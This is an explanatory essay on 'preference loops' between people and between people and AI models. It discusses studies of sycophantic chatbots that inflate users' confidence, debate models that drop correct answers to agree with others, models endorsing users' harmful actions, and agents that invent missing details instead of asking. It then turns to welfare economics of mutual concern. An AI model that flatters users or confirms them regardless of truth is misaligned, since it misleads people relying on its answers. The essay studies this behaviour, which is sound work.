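People often ask for advice in order to find out what they want. Someone who leans slightly towards taking a job may let this show when they ask a chatbot about it. If the chatbot agrees because of that hint, they may take its answer as independent evidence that they should take the job.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that a chatbot's agreement can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly from their beliefs about the chatbot. As a made-up example, suppose 100 people are each 60% confident about which of two jobs they would enjoy more, and 60 of them are right. They assume that the chatbot agrees four times as often with people who are right as with people who are wrong. One agreeable reply raises their confidence to 86%, and a second raises it to 96%. But the chatbot would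 have agreed with anyone, so 40 of them are still wrong.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea by asking 557 people to find a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone began with 2-4-6, and the rule was that all the numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it. Between rounds, the chatbot, a version of GPT-5.1, gave them another example. Someone who guesses "each number goes up by two" learns nothing from 8-10-12, which fits the guess, but can reject it on seeing 2-8-14.

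| How the chatbot behaved | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Took examples from a random list | 29.5% |
| Chose examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Chose examples that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Ran the game with no special instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot inflated participants' confidence about as much as the versions with sycophantic instructions. More participants dropped out of the random-list group than out of the others, which may have raised its success rate. But even if we count the 16% of that group who gave no final confidence rating as failures, about 25% of the group found the rule. Contradicting the guess worked better than confirming it, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

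When the question is about the user's own wishes, this is a real preference loop, because the user's idea of what they want depends on the chatbot's answer, which depends on the user's idea. The loop can confirm any starting guess, as in the empty loop between two people who only defer. But the user doesn't stall, because each reply makes them more certain. The random list worked better because the chatbot's examples didn't depend on the user's guess.

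### Models that agree with each other

Developers sometimes have several models debate a question, hoping they will correct each other's mistakes. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) describes how a sycophantic debater can defeat this purpose by abandoning a correct answer to match the others' wrong one. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) cites experiments by Wynn and colleagues in which debate made answers less accurate over time, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. The paper argues that copies of one model do better by checking their own work separately than by debating without guidance.

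This kind of agreement resembles a preference loop, but the debaters' beliefs, rather than their preferences, depend on one another. Their task is to find the right answer, which doesn't depend on what any of them says.

Open-ended conversations have no right answer to return to. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, some between copies of one model and some between different models. Each model tended to end up in its own characteristic style when it debated a copy of itself. When two different models debated, their final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than the final messages from their debates with copies of themselves.

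The models influenced each other to different degrees. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved only about a quarter of the way. Flattery also spread, as models used more of it when paired with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite or Qwen 3.5. But models could pick up a partner's style without accepting its opinion. Grok 4.1, for example, kept its strong stance throughout.

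The best-known case of runaway politeness occurred in conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4. Nautilus' *Why are these AI chatbots blissing out* quotes Anthropic's finding that 90 to 100 percent of these conversations quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of the copies' own existence. The copies then typically thanked each other profusely, and later sent messages made up largely of symbols. Anthropic's 2025 system card, its report on the model's testing, calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

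In later tests, the topic varied with the model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of Anthropic's experiments, describes 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model, in which the copies could do as they liked. Consciousness was the main topic in about 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations and 35% of Opus 4's. The lower figure for Opus 4 may reflect a stricter count, because two copies can discuss consciousness without making it their main topic. Opus 4.6 talked most often about performativity, and Haiku 4.5 about the conversation itself.

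Models other than Claude show this drift too. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B all reached the spiritual or symbolic phase in the first half of a conversation and stayed there, though other conversations in the study never reached it.

One possible explanation, which Ko and Geiping credit to Scott Alexander's post *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, is that each copy replies slightly more warmly than the other just did. If every message is 10% warmer than the last, the thirtieth is about 16 times as warm as the first. The same arithmetic describes two people who react to each other's happiness with a delay, but it applies to the models even if neither wants anything, so the pattern only resembles a preference loop.

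Amplification explains only part of what happens in these conversations. When Ko and Geiping gave two copies of a model neutral roles, the copies' opinions settled at levels typical of that model instead of becoming steadily more extreme. Removing the supporter and opponent roles also made little difference to where each model's style ended up. In these studies, changing the model altered the pattern more than changing the roles did.

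*Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation* describes an informal test in which pairs of Claude models exchanged messages, starting from "Hello there." Some pairs got stuck saying goodbye, which is the closest parallel to two people holding a door for each other. The conversation can't end if the connecting program always requests another message and the most natural reply to a farewell is another farewell. This kind of stall doesn't require either model to care whether the other wants to leave.

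### Asking a question or guessing

People who defer to each other often hand the question back, whereas language models more often guess. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with important details missing and a tool for asking the user. Over 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the work and Claude's 50%, by which time they might already have built on a wrong guess.

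*AgentAbstain* (2026) surveys other benchmarks with similar results. One test of ten models found that they asked too few questions, and that the problem grew worse as conversations got longer. Another found that models tend to invent missing details when they use software tools. *When and What to Ask* (2026) adds that a model that answers immediately may reinforce a user's misconception.

Telling a model to ask more doesn't solve the problem. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to do so either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes models' safe, generic questions to training that rewards them for answering but not for reducing uncertainty.

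How often an assistant should ask depends on how serious a mistake would be. Suppose a wrong guess loses the user 20 minutes, and answering a question that would prevent it takes one minute. Asking then saves time on average if the chance of a wrong guess is above 5%, so the assistant should ask about unclear requests but not clear ones.

Li and colleagues train models to ask useful questions by rewarding them for how much the user's reply helps. The reward is the increase in the log-probability that a separate, fixed model assigns to the correct answer when it is given the reply. A reply that raises the probability from 20% to 80% gives a reward of about 1.39, while a rise from 20% to 22% gives about 0.10. A second reward teaches the model to ask only when the request is ambiguous. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) likewise penalises vague questions, deducting 4 points out of 10 if they miss the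 most important unknown.

A clarifying question doesn't create a preference loop if the user knows the answer. A loop could form if the user replies "whatever you think is best" and the assistant asks again. Li and colleagues' method and the benchmark in *When and What to Ask* both start from questions with a known correct answer, so neither tests this case. The number game doesn't test it either, because its rule didn't depend on what the participants guessed.

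### Habit or something like concern?

Imitation and reward could explain all of this behaviour. Models learn from human writing, in which people answer thanks with thanks, and further training favours replies that raters like. Neither process requires a model to care about its user or another model.

The results of Shapira and colleagues fit this explanation, because selecting for a higher score made agreement more or less common depending on which answers the reward model scored higher. But they don't rule out concern, because reward could also give a model a lasting aim of pleasing its user, and a model with that aim might give the same answers.

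Cheng and colleagues found that when people described harmful actions, including deceiving others or breaking the law, the models endorsed those actions 47% of the time. This counts against the idea that the models defer out of concern for a user's long-term good, but a model that aimed only to make the user feel good in the moment might do the same.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* offers another interpretation, that sycophancy and harmful behaviour under threat are two strategies within the same relationship between a model and people. If so, changing how a model represents that relationship should affect both behaviours. There would be no reason to expect this if sycophancy were simply a habit of agreeing.

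Researchers could separate habit from concern more directly by changing what the other party wants. For example, a user could respond warmly to criticism and coolly to praise, without giving any instructions. A model that aims to please this user should become more critical, while one with a fixed habit of agreement should keep agreeing. With two models, researchers could have one express annoyance at being thanked and see whether the other stops thanking it.

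Clarifying questions offer a similar test, because an assistant that aims at a good result for the user should ask more often when a mistake would matter. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* distinguishes missing details that would ruin a task from those that wouldn't matter, and *AgentAbstain* pairs tasks that call for a question with versions in which the assistant should simply act. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, so it showed no sensitivity to whether a mistake would matter. A model that passed these tests would be responding to what someone else wants, which is enough for a preference loop, whether or not the model feels anything.

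## Ways to reach a decision

When two people can't decide because they are hiding their tastes, saying what they like can help, but not if they already know that each wants the other to have the last slice of pizza. A couple, or an AI assistant serving both of them, therefore has to know why they are stuck before choosing a solution.

### Saying what you want, "ignoring you"

In *Taking into account another's preferences*, one diner says that, leaving aside the other's preferences, burgers are a bit better than Italian food, which is much better than sandwiches from home. The other diner ranks them in the opposite order but adds that "it's not a big thing", and they settle on Italian. Both say how strong their preferences are as well as how they rank the options. The ranking alone would not show whether the middle option is nearly as good as the favourite or nearly as bad as the worst.

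This remedy suits people who have their own tastes but haven't voiced them. It is harder to follow when A's tastes already include B's. After years of shared dinners, A may report a total utility, believing it is private. Suppose B does the same, and both have concern weights of 0.5. If A then adds half of B's number to A's own, A counts B's enjoyment twice and ranks options by 1.25·u_A + u_B, as if A's concern weight were 0.8.

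Survey researchers avoid asking people to imagine that they don't care about others. *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom, 2004) describes a study that asked British adults what they would pay for a device that made only the driver of their car safer, and then for one that also protected the passengers. The first answer gives a private value. Similarly, A can consider what to order on a night when B is eating elsewhere. This method fails if A values something the two share. For example, A may like the Italian restaurant because it is quiet enough to talk to B, which thinking about a meal alone would not reveal.

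People can also distort the answer by understating their preferences out of kindness. Suppose A and B each have a concern weight of 0.5, and each reports their own preferences at half their true strength. With the original restaurant table, A now values burgers at 3.25 and Italian food at 3.125, so A asks for burgers, while B still wants Italian food. If they had been frank, both would have wanted Italian food. Because each understates their preferences, the other gives them too little weight, and A ends up looking selfish.

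If only one of them is modest, the other gains. Suppose the Italian restaurant is closed and they add up their stated private utilities. Burgers win by 4 to 3 if both are frank, but if A halves A's own numbers, sandwiches, which B prefers, win by 3 to 2.5. If both write their numbers down before either speaks, they can't adjust to each other, but they can still be deliberately modest. B could correct for modesty by doubling A's numbers, but this overcorrects if A was frank, and the experiments on "I have no preference" suggest that listeners already tend to doubt such statements.

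### The shared car

People can also overvalue a shared purchase by counting what they would pay for each other's use. Bergstrom's rule for a shared car counts only what each person would pay for their own use. Suppose the car costs 100. A would pay 40 for their own use and 30 for B's, while B would pay 45 for their own use and 30 for A's. All four amounts add up to 145, but the two for their own use add up to only 85, so they should not buy the car.

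The larger sum counts each person's pleasure in the other's driving and leaves out their regret at the other's bill. A would pay 30 for something worth 45 to B, so A counts each unit of B's gain as two thirds of a unit. A must count B's payments at the same rate. B, by the same reasoning, counts A's gains and payments at three quarters. If they split the price equally, their accounts look like this:

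| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Own use | 40 | 45 |
| Partner's use | 30 | 30 |
| Own payment | −50 | −50 |
| Partner's payment, weighted by concern | −33.3 | −37.5 |
| Total | −13.3 | −12.5 |

Both lose, and no other split would leave both better off, because the couple loses 15 more from the car than they gain and neither cares more about the other than about themselves.

An adviser can cause a bad decision by asking the wrong question. In an example from Bergstrom, Alice and Bob could rent a larger flat for an extra $250 a month. Alice would pay $100 for a study and Bob $100 for a lounge, and each would pay $50 for the other to have the room they want. If an adviser asks each what they would pay for the flat, both say $150, and the adviser mistakenly tells them to take it because the total exceeds the extra rent. If the adviser asks what they would pay supposing that they split the cost equally,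 both say $100, because each now considers the other's rent as well. Asking what the flat is worth to them "ignoring any benefits to the other person" also gives $100, and the adviser doesn't have to guess how they will share the cost.

The extra amounts can be large in public decisions. Bergstrom cites a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina, in which people said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone.

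The test has two limits. First, a project can fail it and still leave both people better off than doing nothing. Suppose B gives A's private utility a weight of 2, A gives B's a weight of 0.25, and B pays for the whole car. A gains 40 and B loses 55, so A's total rises by about 26 and B's by 25. But if B gave A 55 in cash instead, their totals would rise by about 41 and 55. The car improves on doing nothing only because B cares enough about A that a gift would help both. Bergstrom therefore starts from a position in which no gift could help both. Second, even from that position, a large project can fail the test and benefit everyone. Under standard assumptions about diminishing returns, though, private values are still enough to tell whether to have slightly more or less of a shared good.

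The second limit depends on what people care about. In the published version of the paper, Bergstrom (2006) recommends using private values if concern for others respects their own preferences. Suppose instead that A and B each want the other to have a car but don't care how much money the other has left. The last cost in the table disappears, A gains 20, B gains 25, and they should buy the car. Concern for a partner's safety often works this way.

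### When an assistant adds up two people's satisfaction

An AI assistant with both A and B as principals might try to make the sum of their total utilities as large as possible. With direct concern, that sum is

U_A + U_B = (1 + b)·u_A + (1 + a)·u_B

If a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, the weights are 1.2 on u_A and 1.8 on u_B. B's enjoyment counts 1.5 times as much as A's because A cares more about B than B does about A. Nested concern multiplies both weights by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

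With the Italian restaurant closed, private utilities favour burgers by 4 to 3. The assistant's sum is 5.4 for both burgers and sandwiches, and if A cared any more about B, the assistant would choose sandwiches. Over many evenings, A would lose out by being more generous. The rule also rewards people for caring less. If B stopped caring about A altogether, the weights would become 1 for A and 1.8 for B, which suits B even better.

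An assistant that learns from people's choices may tilt further toward u_B. Choices reveal only the relative weights within each person's ranking, so the assistant has to pick a scale. If it scales each person's weights to add up to one and then sums them across people, u_A gets a weight of 0.72 and u_B gets 1.28.

An assistant that adds up private utilities avoids these loops. But A might object that A wants B to be happy, and that the assistant is refusing to serve A's actual wishes.

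### Should concern for others count?

Economists and philosophers have argued over this objection on a larger scale. John Harsanyi's best-known theorem adds up people's whole utilities, including any concern for others, but he came to think that only preferences about one's own life should count. Kaneko and Nzitat (2007), in *A Critical Consideration of Harsanyi’s Preference Utilitarianism*, give each person two separate sets of preferences, one private and one ethical.

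Ronald Dworkin's objection to double counting is about equality. If a society counts people's wishes about one another, a person's interests weigh more when others like that person and less when others dislike them. Suppose 200 people each give C's private utility a weight of −0.01. In the sum of total utilities, C's enjoyment then has a weight of 1 − 2 = −1, so the society maximizes the sum by making C miserable. Anyone who wants to count love but not hatred has to explain why the two should be treated differently.

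According to Bergstrom, however, Michael Hanemann replied to the economist Paul Milgrom that a value based on altruism is as legitimate as any other. Ignoring people's concern for each other can also overrule a choice they agree on. Suppose A and B are choosing a holiday, and A gives B's private utility a weight of 1.5 while B gives A's a weight of 0.1. A walking trip is worth 4 to each of them, and a music festival is worth 7 to B and nothing to A. The walk has the higher total private utility, 8 to 7. But when their concern for each other is counted, A prefers the festival by 10.5 to 10 and B prefers it by 7 to 4.4. An assistant that booked the walk would be overriding their shared preference to protect A from A's own generosity, which neither of them asked it to do.

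Between two people, this clash arises only if one gives the other a weight above 1, but in a group, smaller weights are enough. If A and B each lose 1 so that C gains 1.9, and each gives C a weight of 0.6, all three are in favour even though their private utilities fall by 0.1 in total.

*Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori, 2026) takes a position between the two sides. Its principle of "individual sovereignty" applies to choices, including gambles, that change the prospects of only one person. Society should rank those options as that person does. If A wants B to eat vegetables but B wants a burger, and the choice changes only what B eats, society should rank the burger higher.

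Mori assumes that society evaluates gambles by their average utility, and that people don't care how their own outcomes are correlated with other people's. From these assumptions, he proves that society must rank all options by a weighted sum of private utilities. A's wishes about B's dinner can only affect how much B's private utility counts. If they entered the sum as a separate term, they would sometimes change a decision that affects only B's dinner.

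The assistant's sum respects sovereignty because it is already a weighted sum of private utilities, but its weights of 1.2 and 1.8 still favour B. Mori's own proposal for the weights favours B more strongly. He asks how much each person counts one individual's private utility relative to another's, and takes the geometric mean of the answers. A counts u_B 0.8 times as much as u_A, and B counts it 5 times as much. The geometric mean is √(0.8 × 5) = 2, so u_B gets twice the weight of u_A. (Mori's proof that no other rule meets his conditions requires at least three people, but the formula also works for two.) He acknowledges that the weights would reflect people's prejudices, and that someone with many friends could count for more than someone with few.

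Sovereignty also settles few of the decisions that couples find hard. If A and B must eat at the same restaurant, every change of restaurant affects both of them, so the principle never applies. Mori finds the same problem when three people must fill three houses, since nobody can move without displacing someone. If a fourth house is empty, people can move one at a time, and the principle applies again.

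Counting everything can lead to the opposite extreme, where people's concern for others determines a society's ranking almost entirely. Mori reports a 2026 result by Eden and Piacquadio that this happens if the ranking always improves when anyone's whole utility rises. In a large group, even small weights can have this effect. If 1,000 people each give you a weight of 0.01, their concern adds 10 to the weight on your private utility, while your own interest adds 1.

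For an assistant serving two people, private utilities are the better starting point because they don't penalise the more generous person. The critics' strongest argument concerns options that both people prefer, and the assistant can address it by offering any such option before acting. A would then get the festival after saying they wanted it, without the assistant assuming from A's affection that A would make a sacrifice.

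### Cutting the loop short

Other remedies change how people count each other's satisfaction. They suit a couple who weight each other's satisfaction so heavily that the sums never converge, or who keep changing their minds as they add layers of concern.

The simplest way is direct concern, which means caring only about the other person's private utility. When the product of the weights is below 1, a couple makes the same choices about what to do together as under nested concern, but loses some happiness. A commenter on *Taking into account another’s preferences* objected that happiness is better when shared, because you enjoy the other person being happy that you are happy. Suppose A loves a film that B has no feelings about, so that u_A is 2 and u_B is 0. With weights of 0.5, the film is worth 2.67 to A under nested concern and only 2 under direct concern. If A could instead stay at home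 alone with a book worth 2.3, A would choose the film under nested concern and the book under direct concern. Another commenter pointed out that the loop also makes bad evenings worse.

A couple can instead count one return step, the pleasure A takes in B's pleasure at A's enjoyment, and then stop:

U_A = (1 + ab)·u_A + a·u_B

This method always gives an answer, however large the weights are. It also stops A and B from each arguing for the other's favourite. A now gives B's enjoyment a/(1 + ab) times the weight of A's own, B gives A's enjoyment b/(1 + ab) times the weight of B's own, and the product of these two weights can never exceed one quarter. However, devoted people end up ranking options as if they were fairly selfish. With weights of 2, A counts B's enjoyment at only 0.4 of A's own, because B's devotion to A gives A more reason to choose what A enjoys.

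Another commenter suggested capping utility, either all of the utility that comes from the other person or only the part reflected more than once. The choice matters. If A's weight is 0.5 and A caps all the pleasure taken in B's meal at 0.8, burgers are worth 3.5 to A and Italian food 3.3. A then switches to burgers, because the cap leaves out most of B's benefit from Italian food.

Capping only the reflected part does less damage. In the restaurant example, with weights of 0.5 and a cap of 1, A's totals are 4.5 for burgers, 4.75 for Italian food and 2 for sandwiches, so A ranks them in the same order as before. The film with B keeps its full 2.67. If the product of the weights is above 1, the reflected part of every option that either person enjoys eventually reaches the cap. It then adds the same amount to each of these options, and the couple rank them by direct concern. They become somewhat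 less sensitive to great joys, since a wedding adds no more reflected pleasure than a good dinner, and more cautious about gambles. They can also still quarrel politely, as when the weights are 2 and the Italian restaurant is closed, and A argues for sandwiches and B for burgers.

### Turns, coins, vetoes and deadlines

When both people know what they want and still disagree, they need a procedure. Mutual concern makes the choice of procedure less risky. Pollak (2022), in *Family Bargaining with Altruism*, considers spouses dividing a fixed amount of a good. Efficient bargaining between selfish spouses could produce any division that uses all of it, but between altruists it could produce only the divisions between their two favourites. In the spaghetti example with weights of 0.5, this rules out giving either person less than a fifth of the plate, even if the other has all the bargaining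 power. Pollak suggests this is why wives with few legal rights in the 19th century often did better than models of selfish spouses predict. Because his result assumes the couple reach an efficient agreement, it can't show whether they will stall.

In the theatre seat example, the seat is worth 1 to whoever sits in it. With direct concern and weights of 1.2, each person wants the other to have it.

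| Result | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| A takes the seat | 1 | 1.2 |
| B takes the seat | 1.2 | 1 |
| They toss a coin for it | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| It stays empty | 0 | 0 |

A coin toss leaves each of them only 0.1 worse off than getting their way, and they would each lose far more by leaving the seat empty. They have to agree beforehand that the result is final. Otherwise, if A wins, A will offer the seat to B, B will refuse, and they will be back where they started.

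They could instead let A propose and B accept or veto. The outcome depends on what follows a veto:

- If the seat then stays empty, A proposes that B take it, and B accepts because 1 is better than 0. The person who proposes gets their way.
- If B then makes a proposal, B vetoes and tells A to take the seat. Unless someone gets the last word, this is the original quarrel with rules.
- If they then toss a coin, B vetoes, because the toss is worth 1.1. The procedure becomes a coin toss with an extra step.

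A veto is more useful when a compromise exists. In the restaurant example with weights of 0.5, suppose that a veto leads to a toss between burgers and sandwiches. That toss is worth 2.75 to B, so B would veto burgers, worth 2.5, but accept Italian food, worth 3.75. A, who likes Italian food best, proposes it, and both do better than they would have with the toss. But a veto protects only people who are willing to use it. Anyone in Harvey's family could have vetoed the trip to Abilene, but they all said yes.

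Taking turns gives the same average result as a coin toss without relying on luck, provided that the choice recurs and the stakes are about the same each time. A couple must also specify whether they are taking turns sitting or deciding, because A takes the seat when it is A's turn to sit but gives it to B when it is A's turn to decide.

Taking turns also helps when two people are each waiting for the other to show some concern first, because one of them has to give way under the rota. But a required concession is weak evidence of affection, so B may follow the rota for months without convincing A that B cares.

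A deadline suits people with weak preferences, who lose more by talking than they could gain from a better choice. It needs a default, such as Italian food if they haven't chosen by seven. Without one, they can reach the deadline and still have no decision. If the default is one person's favourite, though, that person can get it by stalling.

A commenter on GuySrinivasan's post imagined one of the two saying that they don't want to be unable to decide. We can represent this by adding a small private utility d to every option except going hungry. This doesn't change the ranking of the restaurants, so d can't settle which to choose. But it can make someone accept a second choice sooner if holding out risks having no dinner.

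It helps two people more if they otherwise only defer to each other. If neither has any taste in food and both weights are 0.9, each values every dinner at d/(1 − 0.9) = 10d and going hungry at 0. Both now want to eat, and because they value all the restaurants equally, they can flip a coin to pick one. As with the slight taste for sandwiches, this fails if both weights are exactly 1.
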